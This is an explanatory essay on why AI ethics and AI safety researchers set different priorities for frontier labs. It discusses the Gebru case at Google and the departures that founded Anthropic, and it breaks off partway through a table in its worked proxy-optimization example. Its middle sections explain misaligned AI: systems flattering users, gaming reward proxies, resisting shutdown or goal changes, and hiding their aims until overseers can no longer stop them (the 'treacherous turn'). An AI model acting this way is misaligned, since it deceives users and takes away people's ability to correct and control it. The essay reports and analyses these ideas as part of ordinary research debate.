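# Why AI ethics and AI safety researchers reached opposite priorities about the same AI companies

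## The two research traditions and the firms they both study

AI ethics and AI safety researchers both study the harms of artificial intelligence, and they write about the same handful of companies. Ethics researchers study fairness, accountability, labour and power in AI systems and in the firms that build them, drawing mostly on social science and critical scholarship. Safety researchers study how to keep highly capable AI systems under human control, drawing on computer science, decision theory and the study of catastrophic risk. The two groups disagree about what the companies should fix first. Ethics researchers start with the damage that firms already do through data, labour, markets and war, while safety researchers start with the chance that people lose control of the systems altogether.

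### Frontier labs and what they sell

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (which former OpenAI staff founded) are the usual examples. Their main products are large language models, which are programs that write text and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer.

Training starts with a mathematical function that has billions of adjustable numbers. The lab feeds it text, the function predicts what comes next, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the prediction less wrong. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any text, but it is not yet a good assistant. So the lab adjusts it again, in a stage called post-training, to produce answers that score well with human raters or with a program that checks them. Developers increasingly rely on post-training for improvements, according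 to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific report. The lab then sells subscriptions to the public and charges other businesses according to how much they use the model.

All of this needs a score that a computer can calculate, and nobody knows how to calculate helpfulness. The lab therefore uses a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what it really wants, such as a rating. Where the proxy and the real aim come apart, training follows the proxy. Misalignment is the name for the result: a mismatch between what an AI system in effect pursues and what its developers or users intend. (The word does not imply a plotting machine. A chatbot that flatters people because raters liked flattery is misaligned.)

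Researchers from the two traditions can worry about different parts of this same process. An ethics researcher wants to know who wrote the text, whether anyone asked their permission, what the raters earn, and who profits. A safety researcher wants to know what the finished model is actually aiming at, whether anyone could tell, and how much worse a small error in that aim would be in a far more capable system.

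### The AI ethics tradition

AI ethics researchers focus on who gets hurt and who is accountable for it. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the vocabulary of 3,555 papers from the two fields. Terms that appeared almost only in ethics papers included racial disparity, injustice, facial recognition and recourse, meaning a person's ability to contest an automated decision. Climate impacts, algorithmic management of workers and data collection without consent were also mostly ethics subjects.

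AI ethics researchers audit systems already in use, interview the people affected by them, and trace where training data came from. In a well-known 2018 audit, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru compared how accurately commercial products classified the gender of faces across combinations of skin colour and gender. The remedies these researchers propose would mostly require institutions to publish documentation of datasets and models, submit to outside audits, give affected people a part in the design, and accept legal liability. The field's two main conferences, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), both began in 2018.

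Its older intellectual roots include work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies (the social study of how technology gets made), according to *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024). Writers such as Safiya Umoja Noble and Cathy O'Neil were warning about inequities in automated systems years before chatbots, according to Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*. Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign on the subject, and Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team until the dispute over the Stochastic Parrots paper, a critique of large language models she co-wrote in 2020.

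### The AI safety tradition

The worry behind AI safety is about as old as the computer industry. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces it to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that "the dominance of the machine" would come nearer as machines grew more capable. The modern version owes most to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. Both described the danger as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Ethics researchers sometimes use the phrase more broadly, to include threats to the existence of a particular community. Effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible with the resources available, supplied much of the moral case for AI safety and many of its recruits.

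*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, written by six researchers in 2016, turned the worry into a technical programme. It listed five problems: unwanted side effects, systems that game their reward, supervision of work that people cannot easily check, safe exploration while a system learns, and failure when conditions differ from those in training. Two of the six researchers, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, later co-founded Anthropic. Amodei, who runs the company, thinks AI could wipe out humanity unless labs and governments guide it carefully, according to Vox's *The AI industry's civil war*.

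Safety researchers mostly experiment on models directly. They try to provoke bad behaviour by attacking the models (red-teaming), try to work out what the internal calculations represent (interpretability), and read the reasoning that models write before answering. Some study idealised agents mathematically, and some make forecasts. They tend to propose engineering remedies, such as better training objectives, monitoring, and ways to contain a model even if it is misaligned. Many also want governments to set tests or limits.

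AI safety's institutions look different from those of AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to safety and had to assemble much of their safety sample from the websites of 35 labs and individual researchers. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), describes a community that formed through career advice, web forums, forecasting and prize competitions as well as research papers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly observes that people worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities, and may have given up some of academia's strengths along with its weaknesses. Governments have since become involved. Over 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, and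 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser.

Less AI safety research is about extinction than the field's reputation suggests. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of mostly peer-reviewed work, found a great deal of research on immediate, practical faults in current systems. The field is also hard to define. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that one simple definition fits badly with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk. Under that definition, a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems, which would include an audit of a biased hiring program.

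### How separate the two groups are

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the divide. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove papers whose main topic was neither, leaving 6,442. A paper counted as purely safety or purely ethics if all its keyword matches came from one list, and as mixed otherwise. They labeled each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers, and mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

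Most co-author links (83.1%) are between members of the same group. If authors in two groups of roughly these sizes paired at random, about half would be.

It needs some care, though, because 51% of those 4,564 authors came out as mixed. Roytburg and Miller do not spell out how a mixed author's links enter the 83.1%, but their other figures give a strong hint. They report that 73.5% of safety authors' links go to other safety authors, and 68.2% of ethics authors' links to other ethics authors. Suppose there are 100 links between two safety authors. The 73.5% then implies about 36 links across the divide, the 68.2% implies about 77 between two ethics authors, and 177 out of 213 is 83.1%. The numbers fit a count with only two groups in it. So either the mixed authors dropped out of the calculation, or each went to whichever side they leaned towards. In the one case the figure leaves out half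 of the active researchers, and in the other it hides how mixed they are. (The mixed label is itself generous: a single ethics paper among nine safety papers is enough to earn it.)

Roytburg and Miller's other headline claim is that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. They make it in the abstract and repeat it in the version they published in 2026, but their results table gives the figure for authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths from a safety author to an ethics author. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the same test gave 86.4%, so nearly all of the concentration comes from a few people having a great many co-authors rather than from the divide between the fields.

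A test of distance gives similarly mixed results. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% under random labels. But the share is just 15.0% for ethics–ethics pairs, so ethics researchers are slightly farther from one another than from safety researchers.

The keyword lists are also imprecise. "Explainability" and "validation" are on the safety list, and "AI governance" and "deepfakes" are on the ethics list, so a fairness paper that mentions validation matches the safety list, and a paper on governing AI to prevent catastrophe matches the ethics list. In a trial on 225 hand-labelled papers, the keywords alone had false-positive rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. The language model later removed much of the irrelevant material, but keyword counts still determine whether a paper is classed as safety, ethics or mixed. Even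 a perfect keyword list could identify only a paper's subject. It could not show what the author thinks companies should fix first, which is the disagreement that matters here. Co-authorship is an incomplete measure too, because researchers read, cite and argue with colleagues they never publish with, and people in the same department can write a paper together without sharing the same convictions.

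Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score how far each paper's text engaged with the other field, and checked a subset of the scores by hand. By that measure, 95.4% of papers mention the other field only in passing or not at all, 32 confront it, and 59 try to join the two fields' problems. Some of this is to be expected, since most papers in any field are narrow, and a paper on errors in face recognition has no particular reason to discuss loss of control. Ethics papers reject the other field's framing outright more often than safety papers do (1.48% against 0.34%). The papers that do engage, whether friendly or hostile, discuss whose values a system should follow far more often than the rest.

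The two groups mostly work with and respond to their own members, but neither study shows that they hold incompatible beliefs.

### The objection that the binary is false

Bristow and colleagues argue that the two-camp picture is a stereotype, and a harmful one because people start to conform to it. In this stereotype, ethics people care about bias and think AI is hype, while safety people care about extinction and think the problem is technical. The labels are also misleading, because concern for distant generations is an ethical position, and a biased policing system is a safety matter for the person it misidentifies.

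According to Bristow and colleagues, the two communities differ most deeply on how likely AI agents are to escape human control. Safety researchers generally expect such agents to become possible if the technology keeps developing, while ethics researchers generally put the chance near zero for the foreseeable future. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a similar split in a survey of 111 AI experts, who clustered around seeing AI as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. Still, 78% of Field's respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so the clusters' views overlap. Bristow and colleagues also find that both communities distrust the companies' commitment to responsibility, worry about competitive pressure and want enforceable rules.

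Some people plainly hold both concerns. Bristow and colleagues cite Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, who argued in *Time* in 2023 that taking doomsday risks seriously is no reason to stop discussing present harms. They also cite Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who called for bridges between near-term and long-term concerns back in 2019, and Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner, who urged supporters of AI regulation to seize their common ground. Deborah Raji, who studies audits of AI systems, and Emma Strubell, who has measured the energy cost of training them, worked on the 2025 International AI Safety Report alongside Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. (Working on a report together is weaker evidence than sharing a view, of course.)

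Other people fit neither camp. Schneier on Security describes a third faction, which bases its arguments on national security and competition with China. In a June 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Jasmine Sun described "AI populists", who see the technology as the latest way for corporate elites to concentrate power. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* notes that one AI bill put the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren on the same side.

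The objection is a good reason not to sort researchers into two groups, but a much weaker reason not to distinguish two literatures. "AI ethics" and "AI safety" are useful names for those literatures, each of which has its own questions, evidence and habits, even though a single researcher may draw on both.

### Four cruxes

A crux is a question where a different answer would change a person's conclusion. Four cruxes explain most of the disagreement over the frontier labs.

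AI ethics and AI safety researchers disagree about where harm originates. Ethics researchers trace it to who owns the systems, who profits and who does the work, while safety researchers trace it to capable systems that pursue a goal slightly different from the one people wanted. ChatGPT's training on human ratings illustrates both concerns most directly, because the same process involved low-paid raters and produced a model that flattered users. Google's handling of the Stochastic Parrots paper and OpenAI's move away from nonprofit control are also relevant.

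The two traditions also disagree about how soon AI will do its worst harm, and so about whether preparing for future systems is prudent or neglects people whom AI is harming now. The main case is the 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI development. The 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is a later check on what each side expected.

People also disagree about whether technology is neutral. Some think it is good or bad only according to how it is used, while others think a system's design already favours some uses and users. The military use of AI models is the best test case for this disagreement.

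The last crux is the practical question of whether someone who thinks a frontier lab is dangerous should work inside it or oppose it from outside. The 2026 resignations are the starkest example of that choice, but the people who left OpenAI and founded Anthropic had faced it earlier.

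## Google and the Stochastic Parrots paper, 2020

In September 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, asked the linguist Emily Bender whether she had written anything about the ethics of large language models. Bender had not, so the two wrote a paper with Mitchell, one of Bender's graduate students and a few others from Gebru's team. It reviewed existing research and included no new experiments, and Mitchell expected people to find it boring. By February 2021 neither Gebru nor Mitchell worked at Google.

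### The dispute

Simonite's *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (2021) gives the fullest account. Gebru had told her superiors about the paper early on, and Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, replied that he would learn from reading it. The paper passed internal review and was submitted to the FAccT conference. In late November, Megan Kacholia, a Google executive, gave Gebru about a week to retract it or remove the names of the Google authors.

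Kacholia put the objections in a document that Gebru's manager could read aloud to her but not hand over. According to Gebru's notes, the objections were that the paper treated its topics "casually" and was too bleak, and that Google had engineered its own language models to avoid the problems it described. The document contained no specific edits. Gebru wrote a six-page response and asked how she might revise the paper.

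On December 1, Timnit Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google explained who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future work. Otherwise she would leave, after taking time to make sure her team was stable. The same day she emailed an internal list for women at Google Brain, the AI lab her team belonged to. She accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and told colleagues to stop writing diversity documents because they made no difference. The next night Megan Kacholia rejected the offer and ended Gebru's employment, citing the email to the list as conduct Google did not expect of a manager.

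Gebru says that Google fired her, and Google says that she resigned. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints her message to the list and the one Dean sent to staff, in which he said that Google respected "her decision to resign". Gebru replied on Twitter that she had "asked for simple conditions first", in a post that ACS (the Australian Computer Society) reprinted. The two sides largely agree about what the emails contained. She did offer to leave, but at a later date, and Google made her departure immediate, so "resigned" is not quite accurate.

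Dean defended the retraction order by saying that Gebru and her co-authors had shared the paper a day before the deadline, when Google required two weeks, and had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru said she had alerted the public relations and policy staff before writing it and had sent it to more than 30 researchers. The draft had 128 references, some of them to work on smaller and cheaper models, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Even if Dean was right about the gaps, missing citations are normally a reason to revise a paper, and the conference accepted this one. By December 15, over 2,600 Google employees and 4,300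 other people had signed a petition condemning Gebru's dismissal, according to MIT Technology Review (2020).

Mitchell wrote a script to pull notes on allegedly discriminatory incidents from her work email. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her on February 19, saying she had violated its conduct and security policies, including by removing confidential documents. Her lawyers said the firing came after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. The paper appeared in March with four listed authors, including Mitchell under the name "Shmargaret Shmitchell", with the affiliation "The Aether".

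In December 2021 Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to do AI research outside the big companies. It started with $3.7 million from five foundations, according to Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research*. Alex Hanna and Dylan Baker left Google's Ethical AI team to join it two months later, and *Tech Workers Coalition* reprinted their farewell letters as *An Ethical Google, and Other Fairy Tales* (2022).

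### What the paper argues

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues ask what burdens the growth of language models creates and who bears them. They start with how much the models had grown. Google's BERT had 340 million adjustable numbers, while Switch-C, which Google published in early 2021, had 1.57 trillion, about 4,600 times as many.

The paper's energy figures come from earlier work by Emma Strubell and colleagues. They estimated that training one model with a method that searches through many possible designs would have emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person accounts for about five tonnes a year. That was an extreme case, and their estimate for an ordinary training run of BERT was about 0.65 tonnes, or 435 times less. However, developers train a model many times before they release it, and Bender and colleagues note that running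 a popular model may eventually use far more energy than training it. Their moral argument, which doesn't depend on the larger estimate, is that the people harmed by the environmental effects are not the people who benefit from the models. They ask whether it is fair for residents of the Maldives, which the sea may cover by 2100, to suffer the environmental effects of ever larger English models when nobody builds comparable ones for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

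Even a very large sample of the internet doesn't represent everyone, because people are left out at every stage. Rich countries and young people are over-represented online, and harassment drives some groups off the big sites. Developers also choose particular parts of the web. OpenAI built GPT-2's training set from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Developers then filter what they collect. One widely used dataset left out every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, which removed pornography and some hate speech but probably also a good deal of writing by gay and transgender people about themselves.

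Bender and colleagues conclude that the training data over-represents dominant views. They also claim that white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in the data than in the population. The evidence for the general skew is good, but the evidence for the stronger claim is weak, because figures on who uses Reddit do not measure what is on the pages those users link to.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argues that social movements change the language people use, while a model keeps the usage in its training data. Nobody can check any of this properly because the datasets are too big to document after the fact, a problem Bender and colleagues call "documentation debt". They recommend that developers set aside a budget for documentation at the start and collect only as much text as it will cover.

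The last part of the argument gave the paper its title. A language pairs forms (words, sentences) with meanings, but a model trained on text has access only to the forms. Readers automatically imagine a speaker with beliefs and intentions, so fluent output seems meaningful to them even though nobody meant anything by it. The paper called a language model a "stochastic parrot" because it is "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" based on probabilities, without reference to meaning. Researchers who mistake high test scores for understanding therefore waste effort on a dead end, and members of the public trust text for which no one is accountable. The paper's example is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The translation was fluent enough to show no sign of a mistake.

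### Which claims later models overtook

Bender and colleagues wrote that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when models do well on language tests, and they doubted that these successes brought researchers any closer to machines that understand. They had some evidence for the systems of 2020, whose scores fell when experimenters removed accidental clues from the test questions.

"Stochastic Parrots" has aged badly as a guide to what language models would be able to do. Current models write working software, carry out long tasks on a computer and prove new theorems. Readers who imagine meaning in a text can make a bad essay look good, but this cannot explain a proof that passes a check by a computer program. Post-training also means that models no longer learn only by predicting text, so the premise that they learn from form alone describes only part of the process. One can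 still define understanding as requiring an intention to communicate, and deny that models have it, but that definition no longer helps predict what a model will fail at, which is what companies and regulators need to know.

Bender and colleagues doubted that even large corporations could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up with changes in language. That smaller prediction has also weakened, because frontier labs now release new models several times a year, although not all of them are trained from scratch.

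The paper's other arguments do not depend on whether models understand anything. A model that can prove theorems still learned from text that its makers did not fully document, and training it still used energy. Greater ability makes some of these problems worse, because people use a capable model more, which takes more energy, and check its answers less. It also does not settle who is responsible when a model makes a false statement.

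### The political-economy account of harm

The case also gave AI ethics researchers an example of their political-economy account, the view that AI's harms start with ownership, profit and labour. In this account, harm results from a chain of steps, each making the next more likely.

In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), Meredith Whittaker, who left Google in 2019 after clashing with management, argues that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came primarily from data and computing power held by a few large companies, not from fundamental breakthroughs in technique. An analysis by Brookings, a Washington think tank, likewise found data, skilled researchers and computing power concentrated in a few private companies. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (2024) traces the belief that bigger is better to the 2012 image-recognition program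 AlexNet, whose creators wrote that faster chips and bigger datasets would be enough to improve it.

Whittaker overstates the point about technique, as evidence in *Stochastic Parrots* shows. An earlier family of language models gained little from being made larger, while transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, kept improving as they grew. So scale brought large gains only after someone had found a design that could use it. But the argument depends only on the claim that nobody can build a leading model without enormous resources, which is true.

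A company that has spent so much needs a return. In October 2019, Google told journalists that BERT was improving its search engine, the core of its business. When one of them asked whether the advertising team was also using BERT, a search executive said that they must be. The pressure to earn a return has grown with spending. In 2025 the AI Now Institute, which Whittaker co-founded, argued that governments and investors were putting billions into AI without a clear path to profit, but that a few firms were still in a position to capture the market.

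A company seeking profit has a strong incentive to let harm fall on people who cannot charge it for the damage. Islanders cannot bill a data centre's owner for rising seas, writers rarely know that their work is in a training set, and the low-paid workers who rate a model's answers have little power to negotiate. This can happen without malice, because the harm does not appear in the company's accounts and nobody inside has to justify it.

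That leaves research as one of the few ways for outsiders to learn about the costs, and the same companies employ or fund many of the people who might do it. The result is called capture, in which research or regulation shifts towards the interests of the firms it is supposed to examine. Whittaker compares the tech industry to the American military during the Cold War, which shaped what universities studied and punished dissenters. She also describes a gentler method, in which companies promote their weakest critics and offer prizes for finding biased code. In her account, this presents discrimination as a bug and leaves the engineers in charge of fixing it. If the research never gets done, regulators have less to act on and ownership does not change.

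Google's dismissal of Gebru is ambiguous evidence for this last step. She had issued an ultimatum and criticised the company to a large internal audience, and she had fought with colleagues and managers before. Some insiders suspected a turf war with other responsible-AI groups that were closer to the product teams. Simonite could not establish who had decided to suppress the paper, or why.

The retraction order is stronger evidence, because it came before the ultimatum and concerned only the research. It also wasn't unique. Nicholas Carlini, another Google researcher, complained internally that company lawyers had altered a different paper on language models by playing down the problems it reported and removing references to Google's own technology. After the scandal, Google announced that research on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams.

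However, Google had paid for critical research for years. Gebru's team had got Gmail to stop guessing "he" for engineers in its suggested replies, and had helped persuade the company to offer only a very limited face-recognition service while Amazon and Microsoft sold general ones. Microsoft advertised press coverage of the face-classification audit that Gebru co-wrote while working there, although its own product did badly in it. These companies therefore did not suppress all criticism. More plausibly, as one Google employee told Simonite, resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising.

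### Corporate money in universities

Researchers who want to avoid corporate review can work at a university, but the money there often comes from the same companies. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for money from any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the table, "directly funded" means that a professor had received a grant or award. "Any tie" adds jobs, internships and support during graduate study, at any point in a career. The percentages cover only professors for whom Abdalla and Abdalla could find an answer.

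| Professors at the four universities | Directly funded | Any tie |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| At least one AI ethics paper since 2015 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The 97% is the least reliable figure, because a summer internship fifteen years ago counts as a tie and a single paper makes someone an ethics researcher. Another 16 professors with ethics papers published too little about their funding to classify; if none of them had any ties, the share would drop to 65%. Professors with ethics papers were also no more likely to have corporate grants than AI professors in general, a finding that Abdalla and Abdalla do not stress. It looks as though companies fund AI research of all kinds, including ethics, and there is no sign that they single out their potential critics.

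More importantly, the study measures exposure to corporate money and not its effect. It doesn't compare what funded and unfunded professors concluded. For that, Abdalla and Abdalla rely on the history of tobacco, where industry funding demonstrably distorted research, and they are careful about the analogy. Lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to open their files in the 1990s, and nothing similar has happened to the tech firms, so they make no claim that the firms intend to influence anyone. They also warn that four elite universities may not be typical. Their argument is that influence needs no intention, because people who apply for grants learn what gets funded. (They do cite one leaked instruction, in which Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone".)

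Companies also hire the academics. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* cites a model based on nearly seven million papers. In the model, highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations. The two groups differ in both career length and citations, so the comparison cannot show which one companies are hiring for, but either way universities lose people who could have examined the industry from outside.

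There is strong evidence of dependence but only patchy evidence of distortion. That is roughly what one would expect whether capture were common or rare, since suppressed papers are hard to count.

### What ownership leaves unexplained

A safety researcher could accept every step of this account of who gets hurt and why nobody stops it, and still object that it does not predict what a more capable system will do.

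Even if a public university owned the computers, every writer in the dataset had consented, the raters earned good wages and the electricity came from wind farms, the university would still have to train the model on a proxy, and the model could still end up misaligned. Whether the model accepted or resisted correction would depend on what it had learned. Every step in the political-economy account is about people and institutions, so the account can't help answer that question. The only part of *Stochastic Parrots* that addressed what models could do has held up the least well.

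The best reply is that a company decides whether to release an AI system, which proxy to train it on, how long to test it and whether to publish a worrying result, all under the same pressure for returns that Google faced in 2020. If firms shape what outsiders can know about AI, as Whittaker argues, they also shape what outsiders can know about loss of control. A safety team whose findings threaten a product launch is in much the same position as Gebru's team was. These are reasons to doubt that ownership is a side issue for safety.

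Still, the reply explains only why a dangerous fault might go unreported or unfixed, not how it arises. Changing who owns the labs would do much to reduce the suppression of papers and the harms that labs leave others to bear, but much less to fix a training method that produces the wrong goal. A government lab in a hurry could also suppress bad news as well as Google can. The Google case therefore supports the ethics tradition's account of where harm originates for the harms in the paper, but it doesn't address the safety tradition's main worry.

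### Gebru's position in 2026

Gebru does not accept that the worry about extinction deserves this much attention. In Gil Duran's *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (2026), a podcast interview from November, she said that "magical machine gods don't exist", and that when journalists ask how she knows, she tells them she is the wrong person to ask, meaning that the burden of proof is on those who predict them. She sees the talk of extinction as a bid for control, because it claims that AI will bring utopia if the right people own it and an apocalypse if they don't. She connects the latest round of it to defence contracts and to the planned stock-market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic. She also recalled that when she asked Elon Musk in 2015 why he feared AI more than climate change, he answered that climate change would not kill every human.

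In Satyanarayana's interview *Timnit Gebru* (2026), published by *Scientific American* in June, Gebru called her field "corporate-driven and sloppy" and said that the first thing to change was its funding, which should come from neither corporations nor the military. As a model, she points to Te Hiku Media, a small New Zealand organisation that builds tools for reviving languages and runs them on its own computers instead of renting from Google or Amazon. Her view of the data has not changed. In August she told Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) that the internet "represents hegemonic views". The programme shares its title with her memoir, which is due in February 2027.

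Her remark about machine gods is a fair answer to people who promise or warn of one. But most of the case for AI safety depends only on a system that is good enough at its task to do serious damage and has a slightly wrong goal.

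## The departures from OpenAI that founded Anthropic, 2020–2021

On December 29, 2020, four weeks after Google ended Timnit Gebru's employment, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving. According to OpenAI (2020), he and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably involve less product development and more research. Chief executive Sam Altman said he looked forward to collaborating with them for years to come. The project was Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's closest competitors.

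### What the leavers objected to

The announcement was much friendlier than the departure. Kevin Roose, a journalist who interviewed more than 150 people for a book, published an account in *The Atlantic* in September 2026. According to 量子位's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026), a Chinese summary of that account, seven people told a staff video meeting on their last day that they were leaving. Jack Clark, who ran policy, had just typed that he loved everyone when the company cut all seven off from the meeting and their email, and locked their laptops. The seven, who called the exit negotiations "The Divorce", had already been planning in a private chat channel, where they discussed which researchers to take with them, where to find money and how many chips they would need.

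The quarrel went back to 2017, when Elon Musk was withdrawing from OpenAI and the organisation needed money. According to 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, another summary of Roose's article, five people described a plan by two OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. The two would auction the rights to OpenAI's future artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most mental work) among governments, including those of the United States and other major powers. They reasoned that governments would eventually seize the technology anyway. In December 2017 Amodei wrote to Brockman and Sutskever that the plan would intensify an arms race, could lead to human rights atrocities and would damage OpenAI's moral legitimacy. OpenAI disputes this version. It told Roose that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered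 selling AGI to any country.

Microsoft's billion-dollar investment in 2019 started another dispute. OpenAI had promised in its charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safer project that got close to AGI. Amodei thought a merger was the most likely way to keep that promise, so he wanted to make sure Microsoft could not veto one. Altman told him Microsoft would not agree. Amodei also started keeping a record of occasions when he believed Altman had misled him. During the private testing of GPT-3, for example, he asked for the list of approved customers, and later said he had found a longer one.

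Some of the grievances were more ordinary. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach* summarises reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey that Amodei tried to keep Brockman away from the language models and felt left out of important meetings, including one with Barack Obama. eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry* lists two conditions that Amodei reportedly set for staying, both of which OpenAI rejected: reporting directly to the board and never working with Brockman again.

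Amodei's public explanations have changed in emphasis. In an interview for Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he said the group believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that models would keep improving as developers used more computing power, and that more computing power alone would not give a model the right values. Later he talked more about people. In The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer*, he said that working for a leader whose "motivations are not sincere" means contributing to something bad. By June 2026, in an interview quoted in Business Today's *Why argue with someone when you don't have* (2026), he saw no point in arguing with people whose vision he did not share and whom he did not trust.

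These later statements come from a direct competitor of OpenAI. Anthropic markets itself as the safe alternative, so it clearly benefits from the account that its founders left over safety. The 2017 email is better evidence because Amodei wrote it three years before he had a company to promote.

Many of the objections were about money, control and candour, and a researcher who held the political-economy account could have raised most of them. But when the founders explained why AI was dangerous, they started with the goals of the systems themselves.

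### The optimizer account

The optimizer account is the view that the worst harms come from systems that capably pursue a goal that is not quite what people want. An optimizer is anything that searches through options and picks the one that scores best on some measure.

*On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) summarizes the argument. Häggström, a mathematician who admits that his sympathies lie mostly with the safety side, starts from the premise that people will fairly soon be able to build machines far better than themselves at whatever it takes to gain control of the world. He then argues that such a machine may have goals very different from ours unless its makers take care to prevent it. He supports this second step with two ideas that he credits to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom.

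The orthogonality thesis states that almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake, can go with any level of intelligence. Bostrom's example is a superintelligent machine that makes as many paperclips as it can. Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to reach a goal, so a machine can be highly intelligent and use that skill only to make paperclips. According to the thesis, being clever enough wouldn't automatically make a machine kind, but the thesis doesn't predict that any actual machine will have a bad goal.

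Instrumental convergence is the claim that most final goals give a system reasons to pursue the same intermediate goals. A system that makes paperclips, one that looks for a cure for malaria and one that manages a pension fund would each do worse at its task if somebody switched it off, and each could do better with more money and computers. Each would also do worse by its present goal if somebody gave it a new one, so it has a reason to prevent that too. If it expects people to object, it has a reason to hide what it is doing until they can no longer stop it, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. The argument does not require the machine to fear death or dislike anyone.

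These two ideas leave out where the wrong goal would come from, since no developer sets out to build a paperclip machine. Häggström answers that human values are fragile, so a small error in them could be disastrous, and that only a minuscule share of all possible goals give priority to human welfare. The second point is weaker than it looks, because developers do not pick goals at random. They train systems on measures they chose for good reasons, so the argument needs an explanation of how a sensible measure can go badly wrong.

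### How a stronger search can ruin a good proxy

Suppose a public hospital, which has no shareholders, wants its patients with chronic pain to be healthier a year from now. A year is a long time to wait for data, so it uses patients' ratings of their treatment after one week as a proxy. A program generates treatment plans at random, predicts each plan's rating perfectly, and recommends the plan with the highest rating.

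Out of every 1,000 possible plans, 999 are ordinary. Their ratings are spread evenly between 0 and 9, and each rating equals the plan's benefit after a year. The remaining plan relies on an addictive painkiller. Patients rate it 10 after a week, but by the end of the year it has done 50 points of harm.

If the program examines *n* plans, it has a 1 − 0.999ⁿ chance of finding the painkiller plan, which it will then always recommend. If it doesn't find that plan, it recommends the best ordinary plan it has seen, which has an average benefit of 9*n*/(*n* + 1).

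| Plans examined | Average benefit if the search misses the painkiller plan | Chance of recommending the painkiller plan | Average result overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.1% | +4.4 |
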